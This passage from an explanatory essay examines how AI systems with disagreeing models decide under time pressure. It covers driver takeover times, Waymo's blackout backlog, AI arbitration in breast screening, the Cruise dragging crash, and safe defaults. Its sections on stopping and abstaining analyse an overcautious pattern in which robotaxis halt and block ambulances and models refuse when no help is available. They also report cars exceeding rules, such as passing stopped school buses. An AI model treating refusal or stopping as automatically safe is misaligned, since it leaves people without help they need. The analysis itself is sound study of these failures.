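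Another remedy is to examine the models' reasons. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, merge the steps that several agents share and have a language model compare the evidence wherever their reasoning splits. Accuracy was about 3 points higher on average than with a majority vote. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the method recovered the right answer 65 percent of the time. A braking car does not have time for the written reasoning and further model calls that the method needs. The auditing model may also share the majority's mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

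### Unanimous errors

All these remedies work only if at least one model dissents. In the shared-cause example, the common cause makes all three models wrong at once, so most of the vote's mistakes produce no disagreement.

| Three models, each right 90% of the time | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that split 2–1 | 27% | 14% |
| Majority right when the vote splits | 90% | 95% |
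| Majority right when the vote is unanimous | 99.9% | 94% |
| Share of the vote's errors that are unanimous | 4% | 87% |

When all three models share errors, a unanimous vote is no more reliable than a split one. The majority does slightly better in disputed cases than it would with independent errors, but only because the models all agree in the worst cases. If the cause affects only two of the three models, as with the camera that B and C shared, the errors do produce disagreements, and the lone dissenter then deserves much more attention than usual.

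If glare makes all three of the car's models misclassify a person as a bag, there is no disagreement to resolve. A majority vote keeps the car moving, no model raises an alarm, and a system that consults a human only when models disagree won't do so. A risk-weighted override can still make the car brake if the models recommend continuing but each estimates a 20 percent chance that the object is a person, though not if the shared error has pushed all three estimates close to zero.

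Unanimous errors also occur outside invented examples. In Kota's test with prediction-market questions, about 2 percent of the answers on which all three models confidently agreed were wrong. The proposed system would not have sent these answers to a person.

To find errors that the models share, designers have to check the models' unanimous answers against known answers. In the shared-cause example, a reviewer who examined every disputed case and no others would find 13 percent of the vote's errors. A random sample of 100 unanimous cases would contain about six more errors. In a car, where shared errors should be far rarer, the sample would have to be much larger.

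## Whether a person can answer in time and answer well

A person's mistakes often have different causes from a model's, so a person can give useful advice when the models share a weakness. But the person has to answer before the deadline, and the answer has to be better than what the system would have done alone.

### How long drivers take to respond

The best evidence on response times comes from cars that drive themselves part of the time and alert the driver to take over when they can't continue driving themselves. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies measured the time from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79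 seconds.

Drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to respond when the danger was urgent and 3.95 seconds when there was no hurry. Those holding a phone or another device averaged 3.61 seconds. In the few studies that tested it, drivers with their eyes closed took about 1.2 seconds longer than alert drivers.

Almost all of these studies used driving simulators, and drivers on real roads may respond faster. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' cars. If these were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, ordinary owners would probably be slower.

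The table applies these averages to the running example, where the car travels at 20 metres per second and must start braking within about 1.6 seconds.

| Response time | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s (manufacturers' cars) | 37 m | Stops in time |
| 2.25 s (urgent situations) | 15 m | Hits the object at about 14 m/s |
| 2.72 s (all studies) | 6 m | Hits the object at about 18 m/s |
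| 3.61 s (holding a device) | None | Hits the object at 20 m/s |

Drivers also tend to respond faster when they have less notice. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found an average response time of 3.04 seconds when drivers had 7 seconds' notice, but only 1.14 seconds when they had 3, the time to impact in the example. An attentive driver might therefore brake in time. However, Liang and colleagues report that drivers with very little notice tend to overreact and control the car poorly. The driver in the example also has to judge whether the object is a person or a bag, and may respond quickly without considering this carefully.

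An average also hides the slow drivers, because some people need much more time to respond than most. Suppose response times average 2.25 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and follow a lognormal distribution, which is skewed in this way. Just over a quarter of drivers would then respond within 1.6 seconds. If the car keeps driving until it gets an answer, asking is better than braking at once only when at least 69 percent of answers arrive in time, the threshold calculated in an earlier section. If the car brakes by itself at the deadline, asking still helps, but it reduces the expected loss by only about 1.7 units, compared with 6.3 for an instant answer. The 69 percent threshold and these loss estimates assume that the driver is right 95 percent of the time, which is optimistic for a decision made in a second and a half.

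The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) gives drivers much longer. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a warning and must strengthen it within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a stop, starting no sooner than 10 seconds after the first warning unless there is a severe failure. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 200 metres in those 10 seconds, more than three times the distance to the object in the example.

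The regulation requires the system to respond to sudden dangers without waiting for the driver. If avoiding a collision would take braking of at least 5 metres per second squared, the system must brake or swerve. The car in the example reaches that point after one second, when it is 40 metres from the object. The driver can override the system at any time.

### When many cars ask at once

A remote operator can look after many cars as long as few of them need help at once. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account of what happened to its driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go.

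Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but their requests for confirmation came in a burst and formed a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on congested streets, which made the congestion worse. As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

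Waymo doesn't say how many requests the cars made, how many people were answering them, or how long the cars waited. That makes it hard to tell how much of the gridlock came from the backlog and how much from the loss of the traffic lights, which would have caused jams anyway.

An invented example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose 50 operators each take 30 seconds to deal with a case. Together they clear 100 requests a minute. If 300 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 200 a minute, and after five minutes 1,000 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then waits about

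1,000 / 100 = 10 minutes.

The delay also outlasts the emergency. If requests then fell to 60 a minute, the operators would shorten the queue by only 40 a minute and need another 25 minutes to clear it.

Time limits can make this worse if the designers handle them badly. Suppose each car waits two minutes for an answer, then stops waiting and follows its default. If the operators take the oldest request first and nobody removes the expired ones, every car that joins after the first minute waits too long. From the third minute onward, all 50 operators are answering cars that have already followed their defaults. Removing expired requests solves that problem, but the operators can still answer only one request in three. The cars follow the default in the other two thirds of cases, even though the designers may have thought of it as a backup.

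In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that something similar may have happened in San Francisco. He has seen inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and thinks they can cause longer delays than a shortage of operators alone would. He also points out that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, so operators may have had to free the cars in a particular order. In its later account, Waymo attributes the backlog to the burst of requests and doesn't discuss how it managed the queue.

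#### Why the requests come together

Operators can usually keep up because different cars run into trouble at different times. Suppose a company has 3,000 cars, each with a 2 percent chance of asking for help in any given minute, and 50 operators who can together handle 100 requests a minute. The company receives 60 requests a minute on average. If the cars run into trouble independently, the standard deviation is about 8, so requests will almost never exceed 100. A blackout that raises each car's chance of asking to 10 percent produces about 300 requests a minute, three times what the operators can handle.

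Systems that ask for help when their models disagree are especially prone to surges in requests. Cars in the same fleet usually run copies of the same models, so a strange scene that makes the models in one car disagree is likely to do the same in others. Fog, a software update or a citywide power cut can therefore make thousands of cars ask for help at once. Waymo hasn't said whether disagreement between models triggers its cars' requests, but any trigger that responds to unfamiliar conditions can cause the same problem.

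A company could keep up with the blackout in the example by employing 150 operators instead of 50. But on an ordinary day they would be busy only 20 percent of the time, and people who spend most of a shift waiting may be less alert when a request arrives. Adding operators would not help the car that has to brake in 1.6 seconds, because each case takes 30 seconds even without a queue.

### How well people arbitrate when they have time

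Even a timely answer may be wrong. Breast screening provides good evidence on this because doctors eventually find out who had cancer. In the British programme, two people read each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues tested replacing the second reader with an AI system that Google developed (*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 2026).

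The researchers used the past X-rays of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. They knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, including cancers that the original screening had missed. One version of the test used the decisions of the two original readers, and the other replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate 8,732 cases from the two versions. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other also checked cases that both readers wanted to recall.

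The version with AI did about as well as the one with two people. After arbitration, it recalled 49.2 percent of the women with cancer, compared with 48.0 percent, and correctly cleared 96.8 percent of healthy women, compared with 96.5 percent. The study ruled out a drop of more than 5 percentage points on either measure, as it was designed to do.

Replacing a reader with AI also shifted work to the arbitrators. Arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283, and more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time would fall by about 40 percent, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

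Arbitration strongly affected which cancers the two versions caught. In the table, "before" means a woman counts as recalled if either reader would have recalled her, which is the one-alarm rule from the section on overrides.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
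| Cancers found between screenings | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the version with AI flagged about a third of the women whose cancers the original screening had missed, more than twice as many as two people did. Arbitration removed most of this advantage, and the researchers judged that the small remaining differences did not amount to earlier detection of cancer.

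#### The 93 overruled cancers

In 93 cases, the AI recommended recalling a woman who did have cancer and the arbitrators overruled it. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers. Another 28 were found between screenings, and 52 at the next screening.

The AI was sometimes right that a woman had cancer but wrong about where it was. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of the 93 cases. The AI marked it correctly in 44 of them, though in 20 of those it also marked other areas. In four more, the woman had several cancers and the AI marked one of them. In the other 36, it marked only the wrong places, so the arbitrators may have looked there and reasonably found nothing suspicious.

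For three quarters of the 93 women, the arbitrators also had X-rays from an earlier screening, which the AI did not use, and could see whether anything had changed. Such extra knowledge is a reason to ask a person, but here it may have misled the arbitrators, because a cancer that has barely grown can look harmless. The display also did not show how confident the AI was, so they could not tell a strong warning from a weak one.

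The AI also recommended recalling 3,124 women who did not have cancer, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it in 2,307 of those cases. Accepting all the overruled recommendations would have produced 93 more correct recalls and 2,307 more needless ones. Overruling them was the better choice unless missing a cancer is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless recall. Many people would put the ratio higher. But if only the 48 cases in which the AI marked a cancer correctly would have led to an earlier diagnosis, the ratio would have to be above about 48 for accepting the recommendations to be better.

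These readers had an average of 13.5 years' experience, had to go through a full set of images before deciding, and could discuss the case with a colleague. They weren't working to a deadline of seconds, so the study can't show how well people would arbitrate in 1.6 seconds. It does show that experts with time to think can still reject a correct warning. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before, so more practice might improve the results, and so might a display that explains the AI's warnings better.

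### Advice that conflicts or comes too late

The arbitrators in the breast-screening study had one AI opinion to consider. When an ensemble passes a disagreement to a person, that person may have several conflicting opinions to consider. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people deal with such advice in experiments with 348 participants.

The participants made simple predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70 percent of the time, and people without advice about 64 percent.

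Three AIs helped more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7 percent with three and 70.6 percent with one. Five AIs helped no more than three. Giving the AIs human faces and names did not change accuracy.

The way the AIs split mattered more than how many there were. On the income task, people who disagreed with three unanimous AIs changed their answer 84 percent of the time. When one of the three dissented, they switched to the majority's answer only 44 percent of the time. The dissenter made people better at resisting a wrong majority but worse at following a right one:

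| Income task, three AIs | Unanimous | One dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps a correct answer when the majority is wrong | 21% | 60% |
| Person switches to the correct answer when the majority is right | 90% | 46% |

Advice split 2–1, as in the braking example, or 4–1 still improved people's accuracy on all three tasks compared with their first answers. Advice split 3–2 did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and on two of the three it left people less confident than before they read it. This is awkward for a system that asks a person only when its models are closely divided, because the models' opinions help the person least in those cases. Showing the person the camera image and the reasons for concern may be better than showing a tally of votes.

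The participants had no deadline and spent about a minute on each case. They also had to read each AI's explanation in turn, which a driver could not do while the car was approaching an object.

#### Thirty seconds in a trauma room

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) set a more realistic deadline. They asked 35 surgeons, emergency doctors and other trauma specialists to treat 12 simulated patients based on real cases of injured children. A recording described each patient for about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

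For some patients, the participants had no help. For others, a screen summarised the findings as the voice reported them. For others still, the screen also gave recommendations after the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong. With both the summary and the recommendations, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no help. The summary alone made no significant difference.

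The recommendations often came too late to matter. In 103 of the 306 decisions for which the AI had a correct recommendation, the participant answered and moved on before it appeared. In many of the remaining decisions, the participant had already chosen an answer when the recommendation appeared. When that answer was wrong, they switched to the right one in 15 cases and kept the wrong one in 51.

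Those 15 corrections are less than 4 percent of the 408 decisions that participants made with this kind of support. Accuracy was 8 to 13 percentage points higher than with no help, so the corrections can't explain most of the gain. Some participants may have waited for the recommendation before answering, and some of the difference may be due to chance, since the study was small.

Giving people the AI's advice sooner can save time, but they may then rely on it too much. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to sick aliens. In the larger of two experiments, some of the 316 participants worked against a clock. Those under time pressure were quicker when they saw the AI's advice before answering rather than afterward, but they also followed wrong advice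 more often. If a person simply repeats the AI's recommendation, asking them delays the decision without adding any judgement of their own.

In a medical emergency, early advice is more likely to be wrong because the system has less information. Designers therefore have to choose between advice that arrives in time to influence the person and advice the person has good reason to trust.

### Asking earlier and deciding in advance

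Supporters of human control can reply that most of these failures come from asking people too late, and that people would do better if they had more warning or set the rules beforehand.

Preparation seems to make people faster. Drivers who could anticipate a request to take over responded about 0.54 seconds sooner, according to Zhang and colleagues, though only a handful of studies tested this. In urgent situations, that would reduce the average from 2.25 to 1.71 seconds, still slightly too slow for the car in the example. Practice had a larger effect, with drivers taking over about one second sooner the second time than the first. However, the two attempts usually came close together, and the benefit may fade over months of uneventful driving.

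A more reliable solution is to ask from further away. With the skewed response times assumed earlier, 90 percent of drivers respond within about 3.5 seconds and 99 percent within about 5.5. To allow 3.5 seconds and still be able to stop, the car would have to ask about 100 metres from the object, instead of 60. To allow 5.5 seconds, it would have to ask at about 140 metres. But both the models and the driver would find the object harder to identify at those distances. The driver would also face more unnecessary questions, because many of the disagreements would have resolved as the car got closer.

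Liang and colleagues conclude that drivers take over better when they have somewhat more time than they need, but worse when they have far too much. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes a similar method but caps the margin. Both methods depend on a good prediction, and a mistake would be most dangerous for the slowest drivers.

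Early requests work best for events that the system can predict, unlike a person suddenly stepping into the road. Under the UN regulation, when a car detects that it is approaching the end of the road on which it can drive itself, it must alert the driver early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds.

#### Replacing many questions with one rule

Waymo responded to the blackout by moving some of the human judgement to an earlier stage. It began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed 30 seconds of an operator's time, operators would have had about 58 hours of work to do in one day. A rule for dark signals takes longer to write than a single answer, but every car can then use it without waiting. Waymo's account gives no results, so it isn't evidence that the cars now make better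 decisions.

Smith argues that companies, regulators and local officials should plan together, on a larger scale, for lost communications, overwhelmed operators and blocked roads. He describes the conditions during the blackout as unusual but foreseeable, which makes them suitable for a rule.

Doctors could benefit from rules about how to use conflicting advice. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that an algorithm can outperform a doctor only by sometimes contradicting them, but doctors don't know what to do when it does. They suggest structured procedures for handling such conflicts. In breast screening, Warren and colleagues mention the possibility of recalling a woman without arbitration when the AI is very confident. People could set the confidence threshold using thousands of past cases, whereas an arbitrator sees one woman's X-rays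 at a time. Such a rule might have caught some of the 93 cancers where the AI was overruled, but the published results don't show how confident the AI was about them.

None of these studies directly compares people who set rules in advance with people who decide each case as it arises, so the main argument for rules is that they save time.

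## Whether a safe default exists

How well a rule set in advance works depends on the action it prescribes. Some systems have an action, usually stopping, that is acceptable no matter what the models got wrong, but others have none.

Engineers describe this difference with the terms "fail-safe" and "fail-degraded", which *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) applies to remotely driven cars. Both kinds of system remain safe after a fault, but a fail-safe system stops doing its job, while a fail-degraded system keeps doing it less well. A lift can be fail-safe because it can stop between floors. An airliner at 37,000 feet has to keep flying, so it must be at least fail-degraded. Parts of an aircraft can still be fail-safe. For example, the redesigned MCAS can switch itself off because the pilots can fly without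 it.

Cars fall in between. A car can stop, but a minimal risk condition is not always a safe state, which Brettin and colleagues define as one without unreasonable risk. Several of the same researchers had earlier concluded that the stop itself can also be unsafe. They simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it, and varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following vehicle reacted.

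Systems often use their defaults when their assessment of a situation is poor, so designers should ask whether a default stays safe if that assessment is wrong. In the running example, braking is fairly safe if the object is only a bag, but less safe if the car has also failed to detect a truck close behind.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres) while pulling over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The reports are partly redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume they show the company in the best possible light.

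A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first, at 21.7 miles per hour, and the impact threw her into the Cruise car's path.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
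| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a mode that gradually stops the car |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Before the impact, the car had a real deadline. It could have avoided the pedestrian by braking the moment she entered its lane, but it took about half a second to send the brake command. Once it had stopped, nothing required another decision within a twentieth of a second. The remote staff connected at most 3.2 seconds after the stop, and they could tell from the video and sound that the car had hit someone. They would have needed some time to work out what to do, but waiting for them would probably have done little more than block a lane at half past nine in the evening. When emergency responders arrived,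 about eight minutes after the crash, they asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

A rough calculation shows how strong the case for waiting was. Suppose that blocking the lane for a minute has a penalty of 1, that dragging a trapped person has a penalty of 1,000, and that the remote staff would always notice the person. The car should move at once only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. The chance was probably higher than that here, because the car had just hit an object that its software had presumed to be a person.

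Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, adds that the car requested guidance but started to pull over without waiting for it, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a side impact. City officials and the public had criticised Cruise for blocking traffic, and Koopman suggests this criticism may explain the rule. The only reason given in the redacted report is the aim of reaching a minimal risk condition. Koopman concludes that a brief wait for remote help is justified after a collision, despite public pressure to clear the road.

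Two other defaults in the same car worked better. Before the impact, the software could not reliably classify the object ahead, so it treated it as a possible person and braked hard, but too late. After the impact, it did not identify a person's body as the cause of the wheel slip, but it stopped the car anyway. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Braking for an unknown object and stopping when a wheel slips are reasonable under several explanations of what is happening, whereas pulling over was safe only if the software had diagnosed the collision correctly.

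### When stopping causes the harm

The complaints about blocked roads had a basis. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 incidents and recurring problems from 2022 to 2026, collected from news reports, public hearings and official documents. In the most serious recent case, a driverless taxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and blocked an emergency medical vehicle on its way there. First responders had to steer the taxi away by hand.

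Other cars on the list stopped in traffic lanes and held up buses and trams. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in one neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In Austin, several cars pulled over during severe weather, as designed, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A car can reach a minimal risk condition and still delay an ambulance, because the condition is meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

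The list is weaker evidence about how often stopping is the wrong choice. Companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently, and Tandon and colleagues call their sample small. A list of failures also leaves out the stops that prevented a collision. Some entries do not involve stopping, such as a car that drove away from police officers. The survey also treats the Cruise crash as a case where a sudden stop made matters worse, but according to Koopman's timeline, the stop was right and the harm came from moving again.

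A stopping place that works for one car may not work for several. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a Waymo that pulled over in an area closed off by cones. Its only other route was a freeway, and Waymo's cars in the Bay Area then used freeways only with a human driver. Waymo said the car had chosen a safe place outside the traffic lane. But other vehicles, both with and without drivers, followed it into the closure, and six Waymos got stuck. Staff took up to half an hour to clear the lanes.

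### Leaving a minimal risk condition

Rules for driverless cars cover how to reach a minimal risk condition in much more detail than how to leave one. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) examine what should happen after a car has stopped. They list nearly 30 reasons a car might stop, including a power failure, sudden ice, roadworks and a passenger's misbehaviour. A remote operator must then decide whether to leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or have it "limp" to a better place.

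The right choice depends on where the car is and why it stopped. If the car is in a motorway lane, the operator has a strong reason to move it quickly. But a faulty car may swerve into a more dangerous position, the connection may drop during the move, and nearby drivers may not expect a stationary car to move. If the car is on the hard shoulder, leaving it there may be safer than sending it back into fast traffic, even if it is working properly.

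Under EU rules, a fully automated car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for a car that has only partly recovered, or for one whose fault nobody can fix on the spot. The EU rule might not have helped in the Cruise crash, because the car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, not to leave one. A self-check could also have repeated the wrong diagnosis.

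After some emergency stops, staying put and moving the car may both be unacceptably dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive itself at all in places where this would happen. That decision can be made before the trip, when there is no deadline. Their analysis comes from two brainstorming sessions of at most eight people and covers privately owned cars. It identifies choices an operator may face but doesn't measure the risk of each.

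In May 2026, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a police officer who was directing traffic at a junction. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the road ahead cleared, the car drove off without a signal to proceed and collided with another vehicle. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep obeying an instruction once the person who gave it was out of sight. The Cruise car likewise lost track of the pedestrian before it moved. Both cars needed to stay put by default until there was positive evidence that the reason for stopping had ended.

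The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its software for such junctions on 6 November 2026. The recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

### California's freeway bar

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes the two recent incidents the department cited. In one, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. In the other, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

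Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company also suspended freeway service in other states, but its cars continued to run on California's surface streets. California's freeway ban will stay in place until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

These incidents were mainly failures of recognition, and a default of stopping when uncertain doesn't help if the car's software detects no uncertainty. Tiền Phong reports that between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars failed to recognise freeway lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. Three more cars entered a marked construction area on 9 November, although Waymo had tightened its restrictions three days before.

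Similar incidents earlier in the year did involve a default, which was the order in which the cars ranked hazards. Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that seven cars had driven between cones into closed lanes in one day. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo's remedy improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. The November incidents happened after that remedy, and the new recall still describes cars that can continue at high speed after entering a closed lane.

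A car already in a closed lane may have no good option, because it may hit a worker if it drives on and get in the way of construction vehicles if it stops. Keeping the car off the freeway avoids this choice, much as Kröger and Brettin suggest. However, the DMV's stated concern was the danger to workers rather than the lack of a safe place to stop.

Waymo had already used a restriction of this kind for floods. In April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo then kept its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely, while it worked on a permanent fix. Slowing down was too weak a default because the car still kept going toward a hazard it had detected.

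### When a model gives no answer or an agent pauses

For a language model, the equivalent of stopping is to refuse, return nothing or pass the question to a person. This is harmless if the user can easily get the answer elsewhere. For example, a reader whose chatbot declines to summarise a report can still read it.

In medicine, the harm from abstaining depends on who else is available. Suppose several models disagree about whether a patient needs a drug, and the best available answer has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 100, answering has an expected loss of 20. If a doctor can see the patient within minutes, abstaining might have a penalty of only 5, so the system should abstain. If nobody can see the patient until morning, the penalty for abstaining might be 40, so the system should answer and explain the uncertainty.

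Abstaining also gives someone else more work. If a busy hospital used a system that escalated as readily as the *DiscernBench* panels with an aggregator, its unnecessary questions would delay the urgent ones, much as Waymo's cars had to queue for operators during the San Francisco blackout. A refusal that tells the user where to get help is therefore better than silence only if help is available there.

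A software agent that is about to delete files can usually pause without harm, because the files stay where they are. Pausing in the middle of a task is riskier. Suppose an agent charges a customer's card and then sends the order to a warehouse. If it pauses between the two steps, the customer has paid but the warehouse has no order. The designers can group the steps so that the system either completes all of them or undoes them, and allow pauses only between groups. This resembles the Simplex monitor, which lets the complex controller continue only while a safe recovery is still possible. Grouping works less well for steps that the agent cannot undo, such as sending an email.

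Pausing an agent also doesn't pause the equipment it controls. If an agent stops giving commands while a valve is open, the tank keeps filling. Its default should be to close the valve, or to hand control to a simple program that monitors the water level. If closing the valve would cut off a boiler's water, the designers need a different default. If neither open nor closed is safe for long, the process needs a backup controller that keeps running.

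### Judging a default against the other rules

Defenders of defaults can accept all these failures and reply that the other rules have to be applied under the same deadlines and often with the same faulty information. If every part of the Cruise car's software had relied on the wrong diagnosis, a vote among them would not have helped. The crash is evidence against pulling over immediately after a collision, but it supports a different default of staying put and waiting for help.

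The table compares the expected loss from each rule in the running example when the average probability of a person is 22 percent. With a truck close behind, the penalty for a false alarm rises from 10 to 50. The figures for asking the driver assume that about 27 percent of answers arrive in time and that 95 percent of those are right.

| Rule | Nothing close behind | Truck close behind |
|---|---|---|
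| Majority vote | 22 | 22 |
| Risk-weighted override, using the average | 7.8 | 22 |
| Always brake | 7.8 | 39 |
| Brake unless a truck is close | 7.8 | 22 |
| Ask the driver, and brake if there is no answer | 6.1 | 29 |
| Ask the driver, and if there is no answer, brake unless a truck is close | 6.1 | 17 |

Always braking does as well as the override when nothing is close behind, but it is the worst rule in the table when a truck is close behind. Asking the driver reduces the loss in both situations, but most answers come too late, so the result still depends heavily on the default.

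A default that varies with the situation is therefore clearly better if the car can recognise the situation. Suppose a truck is close behind in 10 percent of such disagreements. Always braking then has an average loss of 10.9, compared with 9.2 for braking unless there is a truck. But if the car mistakenly detects a truck, it will drive on when it should brake. Even if it never misses a real truck, the advantage disappears once it detects a truck in more than about 13 percent of the cases without one.

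### What varied defaults cost

Every condition the designers add makes the default harder to test. Five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a vehicle is close behind or whether someone may be under the car, can combine in 32 ways, and ten can combine in 1,024. Not every combination will need a different action, but the designers have to check that the conditions do not interfere with one another, and check again when they change the software.

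Waymo's school-bus recall shows how such interference can arise. Its cars had a rule to stop for school buses with flashing red lights and features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the rule and the features worked together until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

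Waymo linked 12 traffic citations but no collisions to this behaviour. It changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the update worked, because most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

A varied default is also harder for other people to predict. A firefighter who needs to reach someone under a car must know that the car will not move. A fire department can teach the rule "After a collision, stay still until a person releases the car" in a minute. A rule with exceptions for side impacts, busy lanes and approaching ambulances may lead to better actions on average, but the firefighter can't tell which exception the car has applied.

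Public authorities can supply some of the variation from outside. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials may now electronically ask a company to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Two minutes is a long time for an ambulance already stuck behind a car. But the request can keep other cars away, and the officials know what they have asked for.

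California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that the department can restrict a company's cars by location, speed or weather. Companies must also report system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Those reports, combined with the required mileage figures, could show how often driverless cars get stuck, which can't be calculated from Tandon and colleagues' list of incidents.
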